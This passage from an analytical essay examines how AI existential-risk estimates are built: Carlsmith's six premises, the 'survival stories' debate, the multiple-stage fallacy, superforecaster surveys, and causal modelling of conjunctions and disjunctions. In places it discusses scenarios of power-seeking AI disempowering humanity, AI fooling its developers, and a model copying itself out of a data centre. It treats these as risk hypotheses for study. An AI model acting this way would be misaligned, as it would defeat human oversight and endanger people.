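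These are guesses about scenarios that Carlsmith and Lifland worked through in less detail than the six premises. Lifland's guess is still useful because it shows that anyone who quotes his 30% as his full estimate of AI risk is understating that estimate.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines how humanity could survive AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

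In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

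Cappelen and colleagues raised difficulties for each story. A technical plateau may not last if AI systems improve AI, and even human-level systems might be dangerous enough if millions of them ran much of the economy and the weapons. A ban needs every country's agreement, but each has something to gain by breaking it. Alignment has to work even though AI systems may compete with people for resources and people plan to control those systems. Every method of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, so small risks build up over time.

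Their estimate covers a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's ends in 2070. Their "doom" also differs from his catastrophe. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It excludes a future in which AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, which Carlsmith might count as permanent disempowerment. Their percentages and his therefore aren't directly comparable.

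They calculated the probability of doom by applying the chain rule to the four failures. They compared this to tossing four coins, each with its own bias, where only four tails in a row mean destruction. They gave results for five imaginary people. In the table, each story's percentage is its chance of success given that the stories to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
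|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The article also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. It reports the resulting range as roughly 24% to 81%, but four failures at 75% each multiply to 32%, so the lower bound should be 32%.

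Modest differences over each story become enormous differences in the total. The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The article attaches this ratio to survival by mistake. The strong optimist gives survival 99.99% and the pessimist gives it 34.39%, which is less than three times lower.)

Cappelen and colleagues concluded that doom has a significant probability, say at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus prevents doom. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping the risk below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will then succeed. They found that much confidence hard to justify, given the difficulties they had raised for both.

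Formally, this is a conjunction for catastrophe, like Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues noted that negating each premise of an earlier argument for AI catastrophe, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, gives a survival story. But Carlsmith's total comes out too low if he omits a way for AI to cause a catastrophe, whereas theirs comes out too high if they omit a way to survive, because their method counts every future outside the four stories as a catastrophe. The failure of all four stories is at best necessary for catastrophe, so its probability is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. A conclusion of "at least 5%" is therefore hard to justify unless the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

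### Stories that nobody wrote down

Dung made this criticism in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary on the survival-stories article. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. They keep getting more powerful, so neither plateau applies. Many or all of them have goals that conflict with ours, so this isn't alignment. Humans can't control some of them at all, so it isn't oversight in any normal sense. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would have to deal with all the others. Dung compared them to people, since no single person can wipe out humanity and large groups who might want to would struggle to coordinate.

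Adding a fifth story, "humanity survives in some other way", to the four named ones seems an easy way to complete the list. The list then logically covers every future without doom.

Dung explained that adding the extra story doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario when all they know about it is that they haven't thought of it. Stretching the definition of an existing story doesn't help either, because a scenario affects an estimate only if the person making the estimate has considered it. Cappelen and colleagues had classed some worlds with many AIs as a limiting case of oversight. But if someone gives oversight 50% while picturing only humans with lie detectors and shutdown switches, worlds with many AIs didn't influence that 50%, even if the definition includes them.

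Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, put numbers on the same problem. The moderate optimist's risk is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all story, and giving it 50% because its contents are unknown, halves the risk to 3.125%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, the same reasoning gives each of them 50%, and the risk falls to 0.39%. This eightfold drop comes entirely from the number of stories, which nobody knows. Grossi added that the unknown stories might also change the chances of the known ones. He pointed out that people are bad at foreseeing what new technology is for. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

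Dung's remedy is to estimate the probability of doom from both ends. Destruction stories, such as a takeover by misaligned AI or deliberate misuse by people, give a lower bound, and survival stories give an upper bound. Neither list has to be complete, and adding stories to either brings the bounds closer together. The lower bound can't exceed the upper, so someone whose destruction stories add up to 15% and whose survival stories leave only 10% for doom has made a mistake in at least one of the two estimates.

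This check is worth doing, and few people who publish a single figure for AI risk seem to do it. But Dung claimed too much when he wrote that it lets us locate the risk "without any blindspots". The bounds hold only if the probabilities of the listed stories are right. Someone who overestimates every step towards a takeover can get an estimated floor above the true risk, and the error won't show if their ceiling is also too high.

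In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that in principle their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. Suppose you want to estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party. You list the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the probability of each. You might have missed a reason, but it would be fairly strange if your friend stayed away for one that wasn't on the list.

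The analogy works for parties because everyone has seen many people fail to turn up to them, so we know the list is nearly complete. No one has seen a civilisation survive or fail to survive extremely powerful AI, and the paper gained another story because of a single commentary.

They accepted worlds with many AIs as their fifth story, but in their version aligned AIs hold back the misaligned ones, whereas in Dung's there may be no aligned AIs. They also offered a simple model in which having many AIs is safer than having one. If there is only one superintelligent AI, humanity's whole future depends on its being aligned. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones secure a share of the world's resources for us, and a cautious person would prefer a certain share to a gamble on the whole. They then gave three reasons to doubt the model: the AIs might fight rather than bargain,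 the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and being aligned might make an AI less capable than its rivals.

If a survival story missing from the list would come true in a fraction *q* of the futures where all the listed stories fail, the true risk is the original figure multiplied by (1 − *q*). A missing story with a 20% chance of coming true in those futures cuts the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 5%, so even a modest omission can make the claim that the risk is above 5% on moderate views false. The pessimist's 66% would fall below 5% only if the missing stories together had more than a 92% chance of saving humanity after all the listed ones had failed.

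The product can also count deaths from other causes. If a nuclear war unrelated to AI destroys humanity, all four stories may be false, and the product then counts that future as "doom by AI". Cappelen and colleagues suggested subtracting the probability of such events, but left the details to the reader.

### Stories that may not be enough

A ceiling also requires that each story be sufficient for survival. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubted this for the technical plateau, because accumulating risks might let AI destroy us even after it stops improving. In her scenario, political, economic and military institutions come to rely on linked AI systems, none of which is powerful enough to threaten humanity alone. This network gradually becomes fragile, until a shock brings it down. Financial crises happen in a similar way. No single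 bank causes them, and the banking system can look sound for decades while its reserves shrink.

If she is right, the product is no longer an upper bound on the probability of doom. Some of the probability assigned to survival should be assigned to doom, so the product could be too low.

Cappelen and colleagues replied by appealing to their definition. If AI systems can cause human extinction over hundreds of years, they are powerful enough to threaten humanity, so a future containing them doesn't count as a technical plateau. This makes a technical plateau sufficient for avoiding that kind of disaster, but it is the same move that Dung rejected for the catch-all. Someone who gave technical plateau 50% while thinking only about whether superintelligence is possible never considered fragile institutions, so they would need to lower their estimate to fit the definition.

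Vredenburgh also thought the definition of doom was too narrow because it leaves out a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues admitted the omission but weren't convinced that correcting it would change the estimate much. If competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to bare subsistence, they asked, why would it stop short of extinction?

### Numbers that forget their condition

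Grossi had another criticism, which would matter even if the list of stories were complete. It concerns the 50% that the moderate optimist gives to oversight. As AI spreads, the best way to control powerful AI will probably be to use other AI, and that works only if the AI doing the controlling is aligned. So he divided oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. By the time the calculation reaches oversight, alignment has already failed, and the methods that rely on it are gone. If the two kinds were equally likely, oversight's 50% falls to 25%, and the risk rises:

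0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi described this as an increase of roughly a third, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of a half.

Grossi accepted the multiplication, and this criticism doesn't object to it. Cappelen and colleagues had defined the 50% as the chance that oversight succeeds *given* that alignment has failed, so anyone who estimated it that way has nothing to correct. But that condition is easy to forget. Someone who asks "will we be able to control powerful AI?" will probably imagine all the tools we might have, including those that the earlier failures have taken away.

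A failed attempt can also change what comes after it. Grossi imagined an AI accident that frightens the world into trying for a ban. Funding for AI research dries up, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. Human researchers have fallen behind and their oversight methods are out of date, so the danger is greater than if nobody had tried for a ban. He thought something similar had happened with nuclear power, where accidents halted research that might have produced safer reactors. The survival-stories model includes only whether a ban succeeds, so it treats a failed attempt and no attempt as the same event. The chain rule can handle this, since the probability for oversight can be an average over both cases, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a ban would need the two cases separately.

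When Grossi then divided oversight into three kinds, adding methods that rely on a ban, the chance that it succeeds after the earlier failures dropped again, to about 17%, and the risk rose to 10.4%. He got these figures from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, and he acknowledged that the principle is controversial. His own example helps to explain why. If we split the methods that rely on neither aligned AI nor a ban into two kinds, say technical monitoring and physical shutdown, the earlier failures leave two of the four kinds available, and the chance that oversight succeeds goes back up to 25% only because the list is longer.

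## Why the number of steps affects the answers people give

Grossi's result changed each time he divided oversight into more kinds, because he gave every kind the same probability. Few people apply the principle of indifference on purpose, but someone filling in a questionnaire about AI risk may do something close to it. If they don't know whether governments will respond well to an accident or whether alignment will be hard, they may write a number near 50% for each. With enough questions like these, the combined estimate may depend more on the number of questions than on what the person believes about AI.

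### What consistency requires

Soares writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if people try to look reasonably uncertain at each of n stages, the probability of the whole conjunction ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six stages at one half give 1/64, or 1.6%, and three stages give 1/8, or 12.5%. In a disjunction, adding events raises the probability instead. If any one of six events is enough, and each has an even chance given that the earlier ones didn't happen, the total is 63/64, or 98.4%, compared with 7/8, or 87.5%, for three events.

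Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between 1.6% and 12.5%, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Those are the totals from answering 50% to every premise in a list of six and a list of three, so he worried that the method had produced most of the answer. But Carlsmith's six numbers run from 40% to 95%, and his three-premise version also comes to about 5%, whereas someone answering purely out of habit would have reached a higher total with the shorter list. The agreement between his two totals is only weak evidence in his favour, since he probably had one in mind when he worked out the other.

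Splitting a stage must not change the total. Carlsmith put his disempowerment premise at 40%. Suppose we split it into two steps: AI systems gain control of at least one major country, and then they disempower nearly everyone else. The two new probabilities have to multiply to 40%, as 80% and 50% do. Someone who writes 50% for both gets 25%, which lowers Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 3.2% without any new evidence about AI.

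If we divide an event with probability p into n equally likely stages, each stage must have a probability equal to the nth root of p. The first three columns of percentages below show this probability, and the last two show the result when people give each stage the same probability no matter how many stages there are.

| Stages | Each stage, for a 5% total | Each stage, for a 50% total | Each stage, for a 90% total | Total at 50% per stage | Total at 80% per stage |
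|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 79% | 96.5% | 12.5% | 51% |
| 6 | 61% | 89% | 98.3% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 12 | 78% | 94% | 99.1% | 0.02% | 7% |

Middling answers can make the total too low or too high, depending on the event's probability and the number of stages. For a 5% event, answering 50% at each stage gives a total that is too low with six stages, too high with three, and about right with four. For a 90% event, answering 50% gives too low a total with any number of stages, and the error grows quickly as stages are added. With 24 stages, each would need 99.6% to reach 90%, and even someone who gave each stage 95% would end up with 29%.

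We can't tell how far a six-stage layout misleads people without some idea of the true risk. If the true risk is around 5%, people who give middling answers to each stage will understate it by only a few percentage points. If it is around 90%, as Soares believes, they will miss nearly all of it.

### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's main example of the fallacy is a forecast by Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver outlined "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, a 2% chance, as New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016) recounts. A 50% chance of passing each of six stages gives about the same figure, 1.6%.

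Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which has three main parts. The most important is that people multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015 and asked how that candidate would do in the later stages. But a candidate reaches the sixth stage only by surviving the first five, and a forecaster who had watched Trump do that would rate his chances higher. A forecaster who gives the first stage 50% and the next five 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% gets a total of 10.7%, nearly seven times the result of using 50% for every stage.

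Knowing this rule may not be enough to follow it. Yudkowsky thought that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. As Silver watched events unfold, he raised his estimate of Trump's chances from 5% in September to 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January, before any state had voted, according to a passage quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016).

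The second part of the diagnosis is that people treat a stage as required when the outcome could happen without it. This is the same problem as routes outside Carlsmith's premises. Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered much in Silver's case. The third part is that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can push the probability of anything towards zero, even when readers supply their own numbers. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

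Silver wrote that most of the problem may instead have been that his early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model. In a passage quoted at the top of the MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he also said that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equally likely stages would each need a probability between 68% and 73% to produce an overall estimate of 10% to 15%. The forecast he regretted and the one he would have defended therefore differ by only about 20 percentage points per stage.

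Trump's win can't settle which of these forecasts was best. Someone who gave him 10% also expected him to lose.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one.

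Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that Yudkowsky may have missed this because it was in a footnote. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business was the chance of that happening given that society hadn't collapsed. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine a series of successes and take full account of what they imply. He had tried to do this when he gave a low probability to a simulation of him being too expensive to run, since a world able to attempt one would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers. But he agreed that the difficulty of doing this is a reason to take such predictions much less seriously.

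He saw no serious alternative to the route he had modelled, scanning his brain and running it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving his body physically below 0.1%. He conceded that his first version had the kind of flaw Yudkowsky described, because its many "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". But he denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

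Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that two bad forecasts don't show it usually fails and that businesses use it all the time. A company estimates what fraction of people take each step toward a purchase, then multiplies the fractions to predict sales. Kaufman thinks these estimates do fairly well, and far better than a direct guess at total sales. But a company can check each step against data from thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe. The comparison shows that the method works when the inputs are good, which Yudkowsky hadn't denied.

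The chain rule is exact for any number of stages, so multiplying many probabilities isn't a mistake. An objection to a long product has to identify a stage that isn't required or a conditional probability that is too low. Soares made the second kind of objection when he argued that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. If he is right, Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth of his six premises is too low, however the argument is laid out.

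### The reverse fallacy

The same weakness can inflate a risk estimate. Suppose there are ten routes to catastrophe that can't overlap, and each has a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 5%. Someone who feels uncomfortable writing anything below 3% will give each route 3% and get a total of 30%. A motivated pessimist can also raise the estimate by listing more routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower one by listing more stages.

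In an example from Kaufman's reply, someone gives a 50% chance to "we go to war" and then, when asked about each country separately, gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These answers are consistent only if any war would be with both countries at once. If the two wars were unlikely to coincide, the separate answers would imply that war is close to certain.

People who argue that a risk is disjunctive rarely add up numbers. They describe many ways for things to go wrong and rely on the length of the list to persuade readers, which makes an overestimate harder to find than in a published calculation that multiplies probabilities.

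Soares's list of a dozen or so requirements for survival can make survival seem unlikely to a reader who finds each requirement fairly likely. If we give each of twelve requirements an 80% chance, conditional on the earlier ones, survival has a 7% chance and ruin 93%. For even odds of survival, each requirement needs about 94%. Soares didn't multiply probabilities, so this calculation can't show where his figure of over 90% for ruin came from. But a reader who reaches a similar figure because the list is long has underestimated survival in the same way that Carlsmith allegedly underestimated ruin. By De Morgan's rule, underestimating the AND for survival can be the same error as overestimating the OR for ruin.

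### What happened when people filled in the numbers

Soares tested this effect on his own estimates. He had reached 77% with three premises, and he guessed that his numbers for Carlsmith's six would multiply to less. They came to 69%. The total fell because his 95% for the alignment premise became 90% in the six-premise version, where strong incentives are a separate stage, and his 95% for the last step became about 90% when it was split into three steps.

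The fallacy predicts this result, but the evidence is one person checking his own guess. He chose the six numbers off the cuff, to the nearest five points, and rounding alone could produce a gap of this size even if his beliefs were consistent.

Carlsmith also collected reviews of the report from twelve other people, two of them anonymous. Nine of the twelve gave a probability for each of the six premises as well as an overall figure. Good Judgment then ran its exercise with superforecasters, which Carlsmith described in 2023. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, reviewed the report separately. They later discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The table gives the median answers and the product of those medians.

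| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Nine reviewers | 21 superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 63% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
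| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | about 5% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the last column, the superforecasters' overall answer is about five times the product of their medians, which seems to be an example of the fallacy. But for the nine reviewers and the superforecasters working alone, the overall answer is only about a third of the product.

Both gaps can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two stages. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. The median for each stage is 50%, and the two medians multiply to 25%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%, even though each person's answers are consistent. With other numbers, the median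 total can be higher than the product of the medians.

Comparing each person's overall answer with the product of their six numbers is more informative. The two match, apart from rounding, for eight of the nine reviewers. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who put the overall risk at 65% although his six numbers multiply to 44%. He raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern in his review. The two figures match for 13 of the 21 superforecasters who worked alone.

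Most of these people probably got their overall answer by multiplying the six numbers. If so, any bias in those numbers is also in the total, and these agreements are not evidence against the fallacy.

Some superforecasters gave an overall risk far above the product of their six answers. One gave 5%, although the product was 0.007%. Their last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, which make more sense as absolute probabilities of high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe than as conditional ones. If so, they made the mistake that Yudkowsky listed first. Another gave 15%, where the product was 0.4%. But one superforecaster's overall answer, 12%, was slightly below the product of 16%.

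The answers also show some of the pull towards the middle. Of the 45 answers that the nine reviewers gave to the first five premises, 42 lie between 10% and 90%. People who are unsure would answer this way too, so we can't tell from the pattern whether the reviewers avoided extremes out of habit or reported what they believed. The superforecasters were more willing to give extreme answers. One gave 100% to both strong incentives and hard alignment, and 0.001% to high-impact failures.

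In an extra survey question, Good Judgment explained the concern about the fallacy to the superforecasters and asked whether multiplying their numbers gave a result significantly different from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's write-up includes the question but no tally of the answers.

It does report forecasts made without the six premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six-premise scenario. This difference is also in the direction the fallacy predicts, but the 2.4% covers an extra 130 years and a broader set of catastrophes, so it would probably be higher even without the fallacy.

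None of these exercises can measure the effect of the layout, because nobody assigned people to different layouts at random. Everyone except Soares worked from the same six premises, and Soares chose his shorter version himself. An experiment could randomly assign forecasters to four groups, with the first three estimating the risk in three, six and twelve stages and the fourth working through a list of requirements for survival. If the groups' typical totals differed by more than chance would explain, the layout would be the cause. A fifth group could estimate the risk directly, but its answers wouldn't be a neutral standard, because psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they judge it as a whole.

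People can disagree enormously while using the same layout. Among the reviewers who worked through all six premises, overall estimates ranged from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Kokotajlo's 65%. Thorstad gave the alignment premise 0.1%, and Kokotajlo gave it 75%.

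## Which events are natural causal units

Carlsmith chose the premises that the reviewers and superforecasters worked from, and he believed that some ways of dividing an argument are better than others. He told Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that an argument has a kind of "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation captures.

Carlsmith's example is a prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This really is three events, and anyone judging the prediction should estimate their probabilities more or less separately. Nobody would complain that dividing it this way makes the total probability unfairly low. He thought an overly specific forecast of how a technology will develop over the next five years can be conjunctive in the same way, though less obviously.

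So he rejected general rules such as "don't use many stages" or "prefer disjunctions". He thought it takes "discriminating taste" to find an argument's natural divisions. A good division makes the argument look exactly as conjunctive as it is and shows what links the premises. If Trump got through every stage because he was a skilled campaigner, that skill should be a premise, with some allowance for his winning without it. It can also matter who is making the argument, because a chief executive who describes an overly specific plan for their company can push for every step of it, which an outside forecaster can't do.

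Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. But he thought that survival was more properly a conjunction, and that Carlsmith's estimate of the risk was far too low partly because he had treated survival as a disjunction. Carlsmith thought the argument for catastrophe had at least two stages in its deep structure, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He considered three stages close to the minimum.

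They agreed that an argument is by nature either conjunctive or disjunctive and disagreed about which this one is, but neither offered a test. The answer can't come from logic, because De Morgan's rule lets anyone write the same event either way. If "true conjunctiveness" exists, it must depend on what causes the events and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

### Causes that work in sets

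In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie analysed what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and, say, no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient but not necessary, since an arsonist or a lightning strike could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

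Written out, the causes of the fire look like this:

Fire = (short circuit and flammable material and no sprinkler) or (arson and …) or (lightning and …)

This is an OR of ANDs, and any event can be written in that form. Mackie's analysis also requires each part of a set to be indispensable, meaning that the rest of the set would not be enough without it. If we add "and a coin lands heads" to the short-circuit set, the set still guarantees a fire, but the coin landing heads is not an INUS condition because the rest of the set is enough without it.

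Epidemiologists use the same structure for disease. They draw each sufficient set as a pie and each factor as a slice. Removing one slice prevents that pie from causing the disease, but leaves the other pies intact.

Several such sets of conditions could each produce an AI catastrophe. One might consist of a capable planning system, goals that lead it to seek power, someone who deploys it, and a failure to stop it. Another might consist of a perfectly obedient system, people who want to use it for mass killing, and inadequate defences. Carlsmith's premises describe only the power-seeking set, so their conjunction is one term in a larger disjunction.

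A set of conditions can also have many parts and still be close to complete. If five of six conditions are practically certain, the outcome depends on the sixth. Oxygen is as necessary as a match to start a fire in a room, but people say the match caused the fire because they expect the oxygen to be there. When Soares gave 100% to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build advanced planning systems, he in effect treated those incentives like oxygen, as a condition he could take for granted.

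Mackie's analysis leaves open how finely to divide the parts. "Short circuit" could be split into "worn insulation" and "live current", and both would be indispensable.

### Four questions for choosing units

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, asked what makes some variables better than others for describing causes. He belongs to a tradition whose basic idea is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Woodward's work and the debate around it suggest four questions to ask about each event in a risk estimate.

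One test of whether an event is a natural causal unit is whether someone could change it while leaving the others as they are. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys proposals for good causal models, including a condition called independent fixability, which requires each value of a variable to be possible together with every combination of values of the others. Given a coin toss, any catastrophe is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "catastrophe or heads" and "catastrophe or tails". These two requirements can't both be false, because the coin has to land one way or the other, so they fail the condition and don't count as separate events.

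What is possible also depends on what we hold fixed. In McDonald's example, a railway line splits into two tracks. If there is only one train, "train on the left track" and "train on the right track" are not separate, because the train can't be on both tracks at once. They would be separate if there could have been a second train.

We must also know what changing the event would involve. In a standard example, "raise total cholesterol" has no definite effect on heart disease, because one kind of cholesterol seems to raise the risk and another to lower it. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well-defined when the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Governments react to AI" has the same problem, because the reaction could be creating a safety agency or racing to build the biggest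 system.

One sign that an event is a natural causal unit is that it has its own mechanism, which could break down while the others keep working. Weather, sharks and lottery machines have separate mechanisms. By contrast, an argument might list AI doing one trillion dollars of damage, then two trillion, then three. Each figure adds a premise, but the later ones may add no new process and no new way for the damage to stop.

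We also want the link between the event and the outcome to be stable, meaning it holds across a wide range of circumstances. If a factor prevents catastrophe only when there is a single developer, no rush and a friendly government, we learn little from its probability until we know about all three conditions.

The remaining question is how much detail the description of an event should include. McDonald calls a cause "proportional" to its effect when it is sufficient for the effect and includes no unnecessary detail. If a model copies itself out of a data centre on a Tuesday, the day is unnecessary detail. But a preference for less detail can go too far. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism has no effective constraints on variables, so it either can't prefer high-level explanations or systematically favours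 ones that are too high-level. In a risk estimate, the event with the least unnecessary detail would be "whatever leads to catastrophe happens", which doesn't help us estimate the risk.

One proposal in McDonald's survey helps us decide whether to split a stage. A step *fully* mediates between two others if the earlier one affects the later one only through it. The philosopher J. D. Gallow argues that a model can safely omit a step that fully mediates, but not one that mediates only partially. Suppose we add "AI systems take control of a major country" between power-seeking and the disempowerment of humanity. If every route to disempowerment goes through a captured country, we can safely leave the step out. If an AI could also disempower everyone with an engineered disease, the step is on only one of the routes, and a model that includes it has to show the other route too. Gallow was writing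 about what causes particular events, not about forecasts, but we can use the same distinction to tell whether a new stage is a real requirement.

### How evidence can separate OR from AND

Once we have chosen the units, whether they combine by OR or by AND is partly a question of fact. In McDonald's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window. If one rock is enough to break it, the window breaks when Suzy OR Billy throws. If the glass is so thick that it takes two rocks together, the window breaks when Suzy AND Billy throw. We could find out which is true by letting Suzy throw alone.

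Real causes are less reliable than this, and statisticians use "noisy" versions of both rules. In a noisy-OR model, each cause that is present has its own chance, *w*, of producing the effect without help. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…, with one factor for each cause that is *present*

In a noisy-AND model, the effect needs every condition, but something else may occasionally stand in for a missing one. Let *c* be the probability of the effect when every condition is present, and let *s* be the chance that something substitutes for a missing condition:

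P(effect) = c × s₁ × s₂ × …, with one factor *s* for each condition that is *absent*

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, researchers run AI agents in a simulated company and count the runs that end in a serious accident. An agent may have a goal that conflicts with its instructions, work under lax monitoring, or both. In the noisy-OR column below, each factor has a 30% chance of causing an accident by itself. In the noisy-AND column, the chance of an accident is 51% with both factors, and each missing factor divides that chance by ten.

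| Factors present | Noisy-OR | Noisy-AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.5% |
| Conflicting goal only | 30% | 5.1% |
| Lax monitoring only | 30% | 5.1% |
| Both | 51% | 51% |

No number of runs with both factors can distinguish the models, but a hundred runs with only a conflicting goal easily would, because the noisy-OR model predicts about 30 accidents and the noisy-AND model about five. The choice of model also matters for policy, because when both factors are present, fixing the monitoring lowers the risk by about two-fifths in the noisy-OR model and by nine-tenths in the noisy-AND model.

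Nobody can run repeated trials of an existential catastrophe, so this kind of evidence is available only for its parts. Accidents and near misses provide some further evidence. If harm occurs when only one factor is present, that supports OR. If single factors are common but almost never cause harm, that supports AND. Evidence for AND is harder to collect because people investigate accidents and mostly ignore uneventful days.

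De Morgan's rule also applies to the noisy models. Suppose survival is a noisy-AND of several requirements, and is certain when all of them are met. If a missing requirement has a 10% chance of a substitute, its absence has a 90% chance of causing ruin by itself, so ruin is a noisy-OR of the failures. "Survival is an AND" and "ruin is an OR" are the same claim, so no experiment could favour one over the other. Evidence can distinguish an AND from an OR only when both describe the same outcome in terms of the same factors.

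This clarifies the disagreement over whether survival is conjunctive. In Soares's illustration, humanity needs 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If all three are missing and each has a 10% chance of a substitute, the probability of survival is 0.1%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. Survival is more conjunctive the closer the chances of a substitute are to zero. When Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, he was in effect claiming that those chances are well above zero.

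### Three of Carlsmith's premises

The premise about *incentives* is an OR over motives, and it would be hard for anyone to remove enough of those motives to make the premise false. Profit is a reason to build planning systems, but so are power, status and scientific curiosity. A government that taxed away all the profit would leave the other motives in place.

Carlsmith's doubt about the "strong incentives" premise was whether planning agents will be much more useful than collections of specialised systems. That is a question about technology with its own mechanism, and researchers can learn about it without studying human motives. It would make a better causal unit than "strong incentives", which combines it with motives that are nearly certain to exist.

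The premise about *alignment difficulty* compares how hard it is to build systems that wouldn't seek power with how hard it is to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. It involves at least two separate mechanisms: how training shapes a system's goals, and how easily a bad system can fool its developers. Better tests could make dangerous systems less attractive to deploy by exposing them, without making safe systems any easier to build.

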